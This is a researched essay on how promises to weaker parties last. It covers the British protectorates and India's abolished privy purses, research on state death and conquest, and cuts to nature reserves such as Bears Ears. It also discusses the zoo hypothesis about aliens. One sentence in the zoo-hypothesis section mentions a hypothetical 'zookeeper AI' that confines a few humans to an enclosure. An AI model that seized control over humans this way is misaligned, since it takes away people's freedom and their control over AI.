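The 1909 act that created the Union of South Africa allowed Britain to transfer Bechuanaland, Basutoland and Swaziland to it. British ministers promised to consult the inhabitants first, but did not promise them a veto. South African governments asked for the territories repeatedly over the next half-century, and Britain declined. As South Africa's racial laws grew harsher, a transfer became harder to defend in the British parliament, and after South Africa left the Commonwealth in 1961 it was out of the question. Bechuanaland and Basutoland became independent in 1966 and Swaziland in 1968.

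Britain still sacrificed its subjects' interests when South Africa mattered more. Seretse Khama, Khama III's grandson and heir to the chieftaincy, married a white Englishwoman in 1948. This outraged the South African government, and Britain wanted South Africa's gold and uranium, so it banished him from Bechuanaland until he gave up his claim in 1956. He later became Botswana's first president. Prospectors found the country's first major diamond deposit in 1967, a year after independence. Chamberlain might have answered the chiefs differently in 1895 if the deposit had already been found.

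### The Indian princes' pensions

Britain also ruled about two fifths of India through princes, who kept their internal governments under the supervision of a British official. In the decade before the rebellion of 1857, Britain annexed several princely states, some because their rulers died without a natural heir. Many princes stayed loyal during the rebellion, and Britain then stopped the annexations because it found loyal princes useful. It protected the princes until 1947, when it left India and declared that its obligations to them had ended.

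More than 500 states then had to choose between India and Pakistan. The princes who joined India, like the ruler of Kashmir, initially handed over only defence, foreign affairs and communications. Over the next two years, Indian negotiators persuaded nearly all of them to give up their governments as well. The princes were under considerable pressure. Many faced popular unrest, none could expect British help, and in 1948 the Indian army invaded Hyderabad, the largest holdout. In exchange for their governments, the princes received annual payments called privy purses and kept their titles and various privileges. Mysore's ruler received 2.6 million rupees a year, while some minor rulers received a few hundred.

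India put these promises into its 1950 constitution. Article 291 made the purses tax-free and charged them to the national treasury, so Parliament did not vote on them each year. Article 362 required governments to respect the princes' privileges, but Article 363 barred the courts from hearing disputes over the original agreements. Parliament could amend these articles without the princes' consent if two thirds of the members voting in each house, and a majority of its total membership, agreed.

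In 1970, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government tried to amend India's constitution to abolish the privy purses paid to former princes. Its bill passed the lower house, but on 5 September the upper house voted 149 to 75 in favour, one vote short of the required two thirds. The next day the president, acting on the cabinet's advice, withdrew recognition from every prince at once. The purses went only to recognized rulers, so this stopped the payments without an amendment. In December the Supreme Court ruled nine to two that the president had no such power and that the purses were a form of property.

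Gandhi called an early election, campaigned on reducing poverty and privilege, and in March 1971 won more than two thirds of the lower house. A 1967 judgment had denied Parliament the power to amend fundamental rights, including the right to property, so Parliament first restored that power through the Twenty-fourth Amendment. The Twenty-sixth Amendment then repealed Articles 291 and 362, ended the recognition of princes, and ended all obligations to pay them, without compensation. It took effect on 28 December 1971, less than 22 years after the constitution took effect. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1993.

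The purses cost roughly 48 million rupees in 1970, or about nine paise (hundredths of a rupee) for each Indian, so the expense cannot explain the decision to abolish them. The government argued that hereditary payments for no public service had no place in an egalitarian society. This was a serious argument because taxpayers in a poor country were supporting some of its richest families. The princes replied that they had already kept their side of the bargain by giving up their states, which India was never going to return.

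Several princes had won elections for opposition parties, which gave Gandhi another reason to act against them, but as a group they had too few votes to protect their guarantee. They still kept their remaining private property and had the same political rights as other Indians, while most of Transkei's citizens did not have equal political rights in South Africa.

### How often states disappear

These three cases ended very differently, but they do not show how common each outcome is. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has tried to measure how often states in general disappear. Her book *State Death* (2007) starts from the finding that nearly half the countries on the map in 1816 no longer exist. She defines state death as the "formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state". By this definition, a country dies when it becomes a protectorate, even if its ruler stays in place.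 Her article *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine*, republished by Almendron, therefore dates Korea's death to 1905.

*The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) reports that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, and that about a quarter of all states died violently during that period. The world then had roughly 65 states, about a third as many as now. The average state therefore had about a one in 195 chance of dying in any year, or about 40% over a century. About half of the states that died violently later returned, including Korea, though it returned divided. Nationalist resistance was an important predictor of which states returned.

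States caught between two rivals were especially vulnerable. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, attributes this to a commitment problem. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer state and gain an advantage, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. A rival may therefore conquer a country it has little other use for. Fazal tested this with event history analysis, which estimates what raises or lowers the risk of an event over time. Buffer states remained significantly more likely to die after she accounted for power and alliances, while a state's own power had only a tenuous connection with its survival. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, add that involvement in a territorial dispute also reliably predicts state death.

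Formal recognition seems to have helped states survive. According to Fazal, African and Asian countries that had only commercial agreements with colonial powers were more likely to lose their independence than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that hosted those powers' embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and an invasion often followed. It is hard to tell whether recognition protected states or whether empires withheld it from places they already hoped to take. Korea lost its independence despite having foreign legations in its capital.

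The totals also depend on what counts as a state. Fazal revised the list compiled by the Correlates of War project, a standard source of data on conflict. Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset*, criticize that project's list for requiring diplomatic relations with Britain and France, which excludes whole groups of 19th-century states. Lemke, in *How States Die*, uses a broader definition, which Gleditsch notes includes unrecognized territories such as Somaliland. None of these counts measures what happened to a people's land. The Basotho, for example, kept most of their remaining territory partly because they lost control of their foreign policy in 1868.

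### Why conquest declined after 1945

Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes much of this to a norm against conquest. The League of Nations adopted an early version in 1919, and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter now forbids the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity. The United States promoted the norm and sometimes enforced it, most clearly when it led the coalition that restored Kuwait's independence.

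In Fazal's account, powerful states constrained by the norm found other ways to control their neighbours, often by replacing their governments, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. Hungary kept its borders and its seat at the UN but, much like a protectorate, had little freedom in foreign policy.

The timing is weak evidence for the norm because so much else changed in 1945. Fazal lists nuclear weapons and growing trade among the other causes of the long peace. Nuclear weapons made a major war far more dangerous, and trade gave countries access to resources they might once have conquered. But decolonization created dozens of small, poorly armed states, and hardly any have been conquered. They were too weak to deter invaders alone, so something in the international system must have protected them, whether the norm, the fear of a larger war or both.

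Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) presents the most direct challenge. Using more complete data, Altman found that attempts to seize parts of states remained far more common than earlier researchers had recognized. Before 1945, states that wanted land often started a war and then occupied a large area. Now they more often seize a small area, preferably one with few people and no garrison, and try to avoid a war. If states objected to conquest as such, these small seizures should have declined too. Altman concludes that the risk of war is what restrains states, and that conquest changed because war declined, rather than the other way round. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) reports that his new book, *Taking Territory*, makes a similar case.

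His finding is hard to reconcile with a strong norm against all conquest, but it is consistent with a narrower norm against eliminating whole countries. It also implies that small places are vulnerable, because modern conquerors look for thinly populated territories without soldiers.

Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, questions the other half of the story, that 19th-century states regarded conquest as normal. Korea fits his doubts, since Japan went to some trouble to obtain a treaty at every stage of taking control. A rule requiring consent on paper did exist in 1910, but it did not protect Koreans.

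### The norm in 2026

International law still forbids taking territory by force. Washington University in St. Louis' *Why international law forbids forcible seizure of territory* (2026) quotes the law professor MJ Durkee, who calls this rule foundational and says it obliges other states not to recognize territory taken that way. Durkee was speaking in January 2026, after President Trump had removed Venezuela's president and while he was still threatening Greenland. The UN Security Council is responsible for enforcing the rule, but the United States, like the other four permanent members, can veto any action against itself.

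Enforcement had been weakening for more than a decade. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and met sanctions but little material resistance. It invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, and many countries have kept normal relations with it. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, expects attempts on that scale to remain rare and worries more about small seizures that provoke little response. One of her examples is Azerbaijan's 2023 takeover of Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region that had governed itself for three decades. Since the region was legally part of Azerbaijan, the norm offered it little protection in any case. The Charter likewise does not protect reservations and autonomous regions from the states they belong to.

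Diplomats may also be making conquest easier to legalize. Morocco has occupied most of Western Sahara since the 1970s. In October 2025 the Security Council endorsed Morocco's plan for the territory's autonomy under Moroccan rule as a basis for negotiations. *The Security Council Resolutions on Western Sahara and Gaza* (E-International Relations, 2025) argues that this gradually turns occupation into lawful possession. A peace agreement that recognized Russia's territorial gains in Ukraine would go further toward legalizing conquest.

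The ban on conquest has not collapsed, because governments still deny breaking it. Russia claims that Ukraine is not a real state, and Rwanda denies involvement in the rebel advances it supports in Congo. If governments stopped making such excuses, Fazal would take it as a sign that the norm had died. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a legal scholar quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *The law against war 'appears to be dead'*, thinks the wider ban on force may already have collapsed.

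She also considers whether another power might take over enforcing the norm. China could absorb Taiwan, secure the islands it claims, and then punish other countries for seizing land, since disorder would threaten its trade. The United States similarly became the norm's main champion only after it had finished expanding across Native American land.

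## How well do nature reserves keep their boundaries?

The wildlife in a nature reserve cannot bargain, sue or fight, whereas Korea's emperor could send envoys abroad and the chiefs of Bechuanaland could win over British churchgoers. People can act for the wildlife in some of these ways, but a reserve lasts only while the government that created it wants to keep it, or while that government's laws and courts make it hard to abolish.

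### Legal cuts since 1892

Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues counted the times governments had legally weakened, shrunk or abolished a reserve (*The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, 2019). They searched archives systematically in the United States and the nine Amazonian countries, and added less complete records from elsewhere. They found at least 3,749 such changes in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018, affecting 3,048 reserves. Nearly three quarters of the changes loosened the rules without moving the boundary. Governments removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres and loosened it on another 1.66 million.

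Reserves cover roughly 20 million square kilometres, nearly 15% of the world's land. The area removed from them equals about 2.5% of what governments now protect, whereas American tribes lost about 94% of their land. This comparison overstates how well reserves keep their land, because many are only a few decades old and missing documents make the figure for removed land too low.

Of the changes with a known cause, 62% served large-scale extraction or development, such as mines, dams, roads and industrial farms. Another 28% involved local people's need for land or claims to it. Governments later reversed 24% of all the changes.

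The number of changes is a poor measure of damage. One legal act often affects many reserves. Of the 269 American changes, 186 came from a single 2016 rule that let tribes gather plants in national parks if this did no significant harm. Only 34 of the American changes served large-scale industry, but they included much bigger losses. Two cuts to national monuments in Utah in 2017 accounted for just over half of all the land the United States had removed from protection since 1892.

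People who want to use protected land can also succeed by persisting. Congress approved oil and gas development in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in 2017, after 114 failed proposals over 30 years. In Brazil, reserves that had already lost more forest were more likely to lose their legal protection, so people who cleared land illegally had some reason to expect that its protection would eventually be removed.

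### Hetch Hetchy

Congress created Yosemite National Park in California in 1890. It authorized road building there two years later and removed 30% of the park in 1905 to allow forestry and mining. Hetch Hetchy, a steep-sided valley that resembled the more famous Yosemite Valley, remained inside the boundary.

San Francisco wanted to dam the Tuolumne River at the valley's narrow outlet and use the valley as a reservoir. The interior secretary refused permission in 1903. Three years later, an earthquake and fire destroyed much of the city. The disaster won sympathy for the plan, although broken pipes had hampered the firefighters more than any shortage of water in the mountains. A new interior secretary approved the plan in 1908.

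The naturalist John Muir and the Sierra Club, which he had helped found, led a national campaign against the Hetch Hetchy dam. Gifford Pinchot, the government's former chief forester, supported the dam because he thought public land should serve the greatest number of people. Army engineers reported in 1913 that San Francisco could get enough water elsewhere, but that Hetch Hetchy would be about $20 million cheaper than any other adequate source. Congress then passed the Raker Act, which authorized the dam. The Senate vote was 43 to 25, and President Woodrow Wilson signed the act on 19 December 1913.

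San Francisco completed the dam in 1923, and water from the valley reached the city in 1934. Congress had attached a condition that no private company could resell the dam's electricity. The city sold power through a private utility anyway, and the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1940.

The Hetch Hetchy reservoir is still inside Yosemite National Park, so a map of the park's boundary would not show that the valley is under water. But the failure to protect the valley strengthened the case for the National Park Service, which Congress created in 1916. In the 1950s, conservationists who remembered Hetch Hetchy stopped a dam at Echo Park, in Dinosaur National Monument.

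### Bears Ears

Congress had to vote before San Francisco could flood Hetch Hetchy, but presidents have changed the boundary of Bears Ears, a national monument in south-eastern Utah, by proclamation. The Antiquities Act of 1906 lets a president declare a monument on federal land to protect objects of historic or scientific interest. Barack Obama created Bears Ears at the urging of tribes who consider the land sacred, and his successors have changed its size three times in less than ten years.

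| Date | President | Size (acres) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Obama | 1.35 million |
| December 2017 | Trump | about 228,000 |
| October 2021 | Biden | 1.36 million |
| July 2026 | Trump | about 121,000 |

The Antiquities Act requires a monument to cover the smallest area compatible with protecting its objects. The White House's *Modifying the Bears Ears National Monument* (2026) argues that much of what Biden protected was ordinary scenery, common in the region, or already covered by other laws. It also cites a greater need for uranium, copper and other minerals than in 2017. NRDC (2026), an environmental group, argues in a court filing that the Act lets presidents declare monuments but that only Congress can abolish them, in whole or in part.

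No court has settled this question. Environmental groups and tribes sued in 2017, but the cases stopped when Biden restored the monument. In October 2026, a federal judge in Washington reopened them and required the government to give 48 hours' notice before any work that would disturb the ground, according to KSL's *Judge reopens lawsuits challenging cuts of Bears Ears, Grand Staircase-Escalante*. On 18 November, five tribes filed two new suits over Bears Ears and neighbouring Grand Staircase-Escalante, according to Abourezk (2026), *Tribes sue Trump administration over efforts to shrink Utah national monuments*.

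Utah has also gone to court to argue that Biden's monuments were too large. In June 2026 a federal appeals court let its case continue, ruling two to one that judges can review a president's decision to create a monument. Boise State Public Radio's *Court rules that challenge to Utah national monuments can continue* (2026) quotes an environmental lawyer who expects judges to keep deferring to presidents in such reviews. That deference would protect large monuments from lawsuits like Utah's, but it might also protect a president's decision to shrink them.

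Some of the damage could last even if a later president restored the monument. The land that Trump removed became open to new mining claims after 60 days, and the tribes say the cuts to the two monuments have already led to nearly 200 claims, according to Owens (2026), in *Tribes Call Trump Monument Cuts A Risk To Sacred Utah Land*. Proclamations normally respect existing rights, so holders of valid claims might be able to keep them.

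The tribes have also lost influence over the land. Five tribes had helped manage Bears Ears through a commission, which the July proclamation abolished. They now have five of the 15 seats on an advisory committee. According to the Bears Ears Commission's *Tribal Nations Reaffirm Commitment to Bears Ears Following Monument Rollbacks* (2026), the Interior Department had promised in writing a year earlier to arrange a meeting if it considered any changes, but did not arrange one.

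Congressional protection has been steadier. About 427,000 acres of Biden's monument are either designated wilderness or land that officials must keep fit to become wilderness. A president cannot cancel that status by redrawing the monument, so the 91% cut overstates how much land has lost all special protection.

### Losses inside an unchanged border

Reserves can also decline without a change in the law. In *One-third of global protected land is under intense human pressure*, Jones and colleagues (2018) combined maps of buildings, farmland, roads, population and other signs of human activity. They found intense pressure on about 6 million square kilometres of protected land, more than ten times the area that governments had removed from protection according to Golden Kroner and colleagues. But their map does not show how much of this pressure is a failure of protection. Some reserves included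 farms and villages from the start, and others might have been in worse condition without protection.

In *A global-level assessment of the effectiveness of protected areas*, Geldmann, Manica and colleagues compared 12,315 reserves in 152 countries with unprotected land that had similar features and similar human pressure at the start, to estimate what would have happened without protection. They measured the change in pressure between 1995 and 2010 with an index that combined population, farmland and lights visible at night. On average, pressure grew at least as fast inside the reserves as on the matching land.

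The average combines opposite results from different regions. Reserves did better than similar land in North America, Australasia and the region covering Europe and northern Asia. They did worse in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and tropical Asia, mainly because farming spread faster inside them. But when the researchers looked only at forest reserves in the Brazilian Amazon, Madagascar and Sumatra, they found that pressure grew more slowly inside than outside.

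Geldmann and colleagues suggest that protection can make things worse by weakening local people's rights to the land and therefore their authority to keep outsiders away, which leaves the reserve unguarded if the government fails to guard it. People who lose their livelihoods may also start using the reserve's resources illegally. These explanations are plausible, and the lower rates of clearing in Brazilian Indigenous territories with full title fit them, but the researchers could not test them with the global data. The index also omits hunting, which reserves might reduce without affecting farmland or lights.

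In *Effectiveness of China's Protected Areas in Mitigating Human Activity Pressure*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2022) estimated that protection had eased human pressure on China's reserves by only 1.37%. Pressure still rose in 75% of the reserves between 2000 and 2020.

The evidence that conservation works in general is stronger. *The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer et al., 2024) combined 186 studies containing 665 trials, which compared places or species that received help with others that did not. In about two thirds of the trials, conservation improved the state of nature or at least slowed its decline. The trials covered many methods, including removing invasive species and restoring habitats, so this figure is not a success rate for reserves. Successful projects may also be more likely to be published.

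### Reserves on land nobody wanted

Governments find it easiest to protect land that is too steep, dry or remote to be worth much. Such land would probably stay in fairly good condition anyway, so comparing it with average unprotected land overstates the effect of protection.

According to *What is Threatening Forests in Protected Areas?*, people converted 3% of protected forest to other uses between 2001 and 2012, compared with 5% of all forest. Some of this difference may be due to the reserves' remote locations rather than their protection. If, for example, unprotected forest in equally remote places lost 3.5%, protection would have prevented only one seventh of the loss, rather than the two fifths that the comparison with all forest suggests.

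Matching each reserve with similar land, as Geldmann and colleagues did, removes much of this bias but not all of it, because researchers can match slope and distance from a city more easily than a mining company's plans. Researchers must also choose what to measure, since a well-funded reserve can still lose its animals. Rodrigues and Cazalis (2020), in *The multifaceted challenge of evaluating protected area effectiveness*, distinguish a reserve's staff and funding from how it operates and from what finally happens to its wildlife.

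Siting bias also makes guarantees look stronger than they are. A government that has left a worthless mountain alone for a century has given up very little, so its record is weak evidence of what it would do if prospectors found copper there. Low demand does not always keep a reserve safe, either. In the global comparison, reserves that had faced the least pressure in 1995 tended to do worst relative to similar land over the next 15 years, perhaps because settlers were moving into new frontiers and nobody was monitoring the reserves.

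### The people inside

Many reserves began by excluding people. Congress created Yellowstone, the first national park, in 1872. Several peoples hunted there, and a Shoshone group called the Tukudika, or Sheep Eaters, lived in its mountains. Philetus Norris, the park's superintendent, wanted Indians out because he thought they would frighten tourists. By the early 1880s most of the Tukudika had moved to reservations in Wyoming and Idaho. Norris also spread the story that Indians had always avoided the area because they feared its geysers, which made it seem that nobody had ever lived there.

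An 1868 treaty promised the Shoshone and Bannock peoples that they could hunt on unoccupied federal land. In 1896, in a case about hunting near Yellowstone, the Supreme Court ruled that this right ended when Wyoming became a state. The court did not reject that reasoning until 2019.

East Africa's Maasai herders lost land to conservation twice. British officials removed them from Serengeti National Park in 1959 and promised they could stay in neighbouring Ngorongoro, where their interests would come before those of wildlife. Since 2022, Tanzania's government has been moving them out of Ngorongoro too. It calls the relocation voluntary, but many Maasai say cuts to local services have left them little choice.

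Protection has benefited the wildlife of Yellowstone and the Serengeti, so a reserve can serve its purpose well while treating its former inhabitants badly. Golden Kroner and colleagues count letting tribes gather plants again as a weakening of protection, although it returns a small part of what the tribes lost to the parks.

### Seven eighths of the Solar System

Some writers want to extend nature reserves into space. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) reviews several proposals to protect other worlds and finds that all of them cite precedents on Earth, such as the Antarctic Treaty or the US Wilderness Act of 1964, to show that the idea is workable.

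The one-eighth plan that Universe Today described comes from *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019). The limit covers planets, moons, asteroids and comets, but not the Sun, and applies while the economy is growing exponentially. Elvis and Milligan use the Wilderness Act's definition of wilderness as a place where "man himself is a visitor who does not remain", and distance themselves from the idea of wilderness as whatever is left after a government has cleared Indigenous people from the land.

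Elvis and Milligan assume growth of 3.5% a year, roughly the rate at which iron use has grown since the early Industrial Revolution. The time it takes to double is

ln 2 / ln 1.035 ≈ 20 years.

The three doublings from one eighth to everything would leave about 60 years to convert the whole economy to recycling. At 10% growth, they would leave only 22 years.

Elvis and Milligan estimate that the main asteroid belt contains about a billion billion tonnes of iron. An eighth of that is roughly 1.5 million times the known reserves on Earth, but that is only about 20 doublings, so the economy could reach the limit in 400 years. The Kuiper Belt, a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, but using all of it would delay exhaustion by only about 60 years.

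Elvis and Milligan chose one eighth as a compromise. A quarter would leave only 40 years to react, while a much lower limit would depend on growth forecasts that small errors could make badly wrong. They want people to agree on the rule now, before anyone has invested in breaking it.

The rule does not protect any particular place. Miners could use a quarter of one region if they left a comparable one untouched, and the parties would have to negotiate how to compare an asteroid's mass with a planet's surface. This flexibility might make the rule easier to accept, but it would also help miners argue that they had not yet reached the limit.

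Enforcement is harder still. Elvis and Milligan doubt that any central authority could control the Solar System. They credit Soviet rule with preserving Belovezhskaya, an ancient forest in eastern Europe, but note that much of it is at risk now that the Soviet Union is gone. They would rely instead on continuing negotiation among everyone with a legitimate interest, which would presumably include the mining companies. The rule would cost those companies almost nothing for most of four centuries, but by the time it required them to stop, their industry would be about a million times larger than today's.

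## Could advanced civilizations be leaving Earth alone as a reserve?

Some astronomers have suggested that Earth is already a nature reserve, and that humans are among the animals it protects. They were trying to answer a question the physicist Enrico Fermi asked at Los Alamos in 1950: "Where is everybody?" Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, explains why the question is puzzling. Planets are common, physics and chemistry work the same way everywhere, and life appeared early in Earth's history. The galaxy's rocky planets are about 7 billion years old on average, compared with Earth's 4.5 billion. If technology usually takes as long to develop as it did here, the average civilization should be about 2.5 billion years ahead of humanity.

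Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) describes a model by Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman in which colonists never travel faster than 1% of the speed of light but still spread about 500 light years in 250,000 years. At that pace, they would cross the galaxy in under 50 million years. Yet nobody has found any trace of such colonists, and if they had taken over Earth long ago, humans would probably never have evolved.

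The colonists might have missed Earth by accident, but this is unlikely under the model. Most large gaps in the colonized region eventually filled up, and the widest that Hair and Hedman found was about 30 light years across. Human radio signals have already travelled much further than that.

### Ball's zoo and Fogg's interdict

In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the astronomer John Ball suggested that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and has deliberately set humanity aside in "a wilderness area or zoo". He compared Earth to the reserves where people let other species develop naturally, and argued that animals in a perfect zoo would not know they had keepers. Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?* (2024) notes that Olaf Stapledon had imagined something similar in his 1937 novel *Star Maker*.

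Ball's keepers mainly want knowledge. According to *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012), he considered versions in which the keepers might ban all visits, allow a few scientists to watch discreetly, interfere occasionally, or treat the whole planet as a laboratory experiment. They would need patience, but perhaps not much by their own standards. Nielsen (2015), in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, points out that 10,000 years of human civilization would be only 1% of the history of a million-year-old civilization. Unlike Tegmark's zookeeper AI, which confines a few humans to an enclosure, Ball's keepers leave the whole planet to run itself.

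Martyn Fogg's "interdict hypothesis" of 1987 gives agreement between civilizations a larger role than Ball's zoo hypothesis, in which a single civilization could control this part of the galaxy. In Fogg's account, the earliest civilizations spread until they met, and then agreed not to interfere with planets that had their own life. He thought knowledge would be the most valuable resource for civilizations that already had plenty of matter and energy. A culture that developed independently could produce ideas that its neighbours would never have had, but contact might make it more like them. *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (Forgan 2016) describes the ban as protecting both humanity and the other civilizations.

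The keepers could also have an ethical motive, since contact can badly harm a less powerful society, as it did the Great Andamanese. Their motive would affect how well they protected Earth. Researchers who wanted an undisturbed record would have a reason to let an asteroid hit the planet, while guardians who cared about its inhabitants would have a reason to stop it. Nobody stopped the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, so any keepers at the time were acting more like researchers than guardians.

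### One defector is enough

Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, notes that a ban on contact fails if even one civilization breaks it, and that agreement becomes less likely as more civilizations arise.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose 100 civilizations could contact Earth, and each independently has a 99% chance of complying with the ban. The chance that all of them comply is

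0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

With 1,000 civilizations, it falls to

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. For even odds that all 1,000 comply, each would have to be about 99.93% reliable.

The same arithmetic applies to one civilization over time. If it has a 99% chance of keeping the ban through any given million years, the chance that it keeps the ban for 100 million years is again 37%, and life on Earth is far older than that.

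The calculation assumes that every decision is independent, so it overstates the danger if civilizations learn their policies from each other or if those that support the ban can stop the rest. It also assumes that humans would notice a violation, although a brief visit 300 million years ago might have left nothing to find.

The keepers of such a reserve could find it difficult to keep other civilizations out. Cambias (2024), in *The Zoo Hypothesis*, argues that they would have to prevent expanding civilizations from entering the region around the Solar System. A critic quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) adds that they would have to warn those civilizations to stay away. Shooting at their starships instead might start a war with an opponent that controlled many star systems. But a warning clear enough for strangers to understand might also reach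 Earth and reveal the keepers. Paul Gilster, who runs the site and has some sympathy for the zoo hypothesis, replies that if it is right, there are probably hardly any other intelligent species nearby. The keepers would then have few civilizations to keep out.

North Sentinel is a single small island under one government, India's, so it is easier to close off than Earth would be, but outsiders have still landed there. A human reserve would face a similar problem if several competing digital powers could reach it.

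### Could the first civilization set the rules?

Civilizations would not be choosing independently if they had all learned the same rule from one predecessor. Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, used Monte Carlo simulation to estimate how long the first civilization might have had the galaxy to itself. This method repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values to find the range of likely results.

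In Hair's model, the dates at which civilizations appear follow a bell curve. Few civilizations fall in the early tail, so the gap between the first and second is usually far longer than the gaps near the middle. Even in a crowded galaxy, the first few gaps are as long as geological epochs. Forgan puts the first civilization's time alone in the model at up to 300 million years.

With that head start, the first civilization could reach the home planets of later ones before intelligent life evolved there. It could ban the colonization of inhabited planets and teach the ban to each new civilization, which could pass it on after the first had died out. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, Hair concludes that either humans are alone in the galaxy, or someone came this way and "deliberately left us alone".

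Forgan objected in 2011 that Hair had left out distance. Influence cannot travel faster than light, so one civilization can pass its rules to another only if its signals arrive before the newcomer has developed customs of its own. Forgan tests this with

H = (cT)² − D²

where T is the time between the appearance of the two civilizations, D is the distance between them, and c is the speed of light. If H is negative, the signal arrives too late. Suppose a civilization appears 5,000 years after its predecessor and 20,000 light years away. It would have 15,000 years to form its own policy before it heard anything.

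Forgan applied the test to simulated galaxies in which each civilization had to influence the next one to appear. This "chain of culture" broke at least once in each of the 30 runs when civilizations were rare. It almost never held when they were common, because new civilizations appeared too soon after one another.

This test is stricter than Hair's argument requires. If the first civilization survives, it can teach every newcomer itself, even if two later ones fail to reach each other in time. Forgan's simplest model places civilizations in a ring of the galaxy that light could cross in under 60,000 years, far less than a head start of millions of years. He accepts that one very long-lived early civilization could repair the chain of contact, but considers this improbable.

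His 2016 study counts how many separate groups would form. It places civilizations at random in a ring between roughly 20,000 and 33,000 light years from the galaxy's centre, and gives each one a starting date and a lifespan. The earliest civilization leads the first group. Another civilization joins if the leader's signals reach it before it can receive them, and if both civilizations exist at the same time. The earliest civilization left out then starts a new group, and the process repeats until every civilization belongs to a group.

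When civilizations lasted 100,000 years on average and their starting dates had a standard deviation of 100 million years, each one formed its own group unless there were more than about 300 of them. This is because, by a rough calculation, 300 civilizations would appear more than 800,000 years apart on average even at the busiest time, so most would die out long before the next one arose. When the standard deviation was only 1 million years and there were over 1,000 civilizations, the number of groups fell to about three.

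With 500 civilizations, a single group formed only if the civilizations lasted more than about 250,000 years on average. Forgan concludes that a single "Galactic Club" would generally require many civilizations that appeared close together in time and lasted several million years. He thinks this unlikely, because no known process could synchronize evolution across the galaxy. Gamma-ray bursts, for example, can sterilize planets, but their range is too short.

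These results depend on the assumption that a civilization's influence ends when it dies. Hair allowed for a tradition that outlived its founders, and automated probes might also preserve one. Forgan claims that a single ancient, long-lived civilization would fail to unite the galaxy, but he bases this on runs in which lifespans varied widely and the longest-lived civilization was not necessarily the first.

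Separate groups might still agree on a common policy after they met, or a powerful group might impose one. Forgan thinks a galaxy-wide ban would probably be imposed, perhaps against the wishes of many civilizations. A single group could also protect only its own region, including Earth. This would be enough to maintain a reserve, but it would not explain why the rest of the galaxy seems silent, because guards around the Solar System could not hide distant civilizations' signals or giant structures.

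### "The zoo hypothesis or nothing"

*Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations* (Crawford and Schulze-Makuch, *Nature Astronomy*, 2023) reviewed the proposed answers to Fermi's question and kept only two: technological civilizations are extremely rare or absent in the galaxy, or they exist and are deliberately hiding. Other explanations, such as a preference for staying at home, also have a defector problem because they must apply to almost every civilization.

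Crawford explains why short lifespans would not solve the puzzle. On very optimistic assumptions, one technological civilization arises in the galaxy every year. If each lasts 1,000 years, only about 1,000 exist now and the nearest is probably thousands of light years away, so it would not be surprising that humans have not heard from them. But about 10 billion would have existed over the galaxy's history, and some of them should have had time to visit the Solar System. If all 10 billion could have reached Earth, and each decided independently whether to obey a ban, each would need a less than one in 14 billion chance of breaking it for there to be even odds that they all obeyed.

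Critics think the zoo hypothesis requires too much agreement among civilizations. Free Astronomy Magazine (2024) objects that it would require something like a galactic government, and compares it to the "Prime Directive" in *Star Trek*, a rule against interfering with less advanced societies. The magazine sees this as projecting human politics onto aliens.

By 2026 Crawford had a similar objection. He sees no reason why many civilizations would all follow the same rules, so he thinks the zoo hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with a galaxy where they are common. He concludes that optimistic estimates of their number are probably wrong, perhaps because life, intelligence or technology rarely develops. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible if there are only a few other civilizations and they happen to favour restraint. This version mostly avoids the problem of getting every civilization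 to comply, but it is incompatible with Ball's suggestion that intelligent life is almost everywhere.

### Why the hypothesis is hard to test

According to Universe Today, Ball predicted that humans would never find the civilizations leaving Earth alone, because they don't want to be found and have the technology to stay hidden. An empty galaxy would look the same to us. If silence is certain under both explanations, another century of it would not be evidence for one over the other.

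According to HowStuffWorks' *The Zoo Hypothesis*, William Newman and Carl Sagan suggested that detecting alien communications would count against the zoo hypothesis. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) recommends sending a message to any observers, in case they are waiting for humanity to make the first move. A reply would be decisive, but silence would prove little, since the observers might think humans were not ready.

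Crawford suggests looking for evidence that keepers would find harder to suppress. Mining and construction in space would create enormous amounts of debris, and the pressure of starlight would push the smallest specks out of their home systems. Some of these "Arkhipov particles", named after the researcher A. V. Arkhipov, might have drifted past any quarantine and settled in the Moon's soil. They would probably be about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and scientists might recognize them as fragments of unusual alloys. Finding many of them would make it unlikely that civilizations are extremely rare. This would strengthen the zoo hypothesis by weakening its main rival, but it would not show that anyone had protected Earth.

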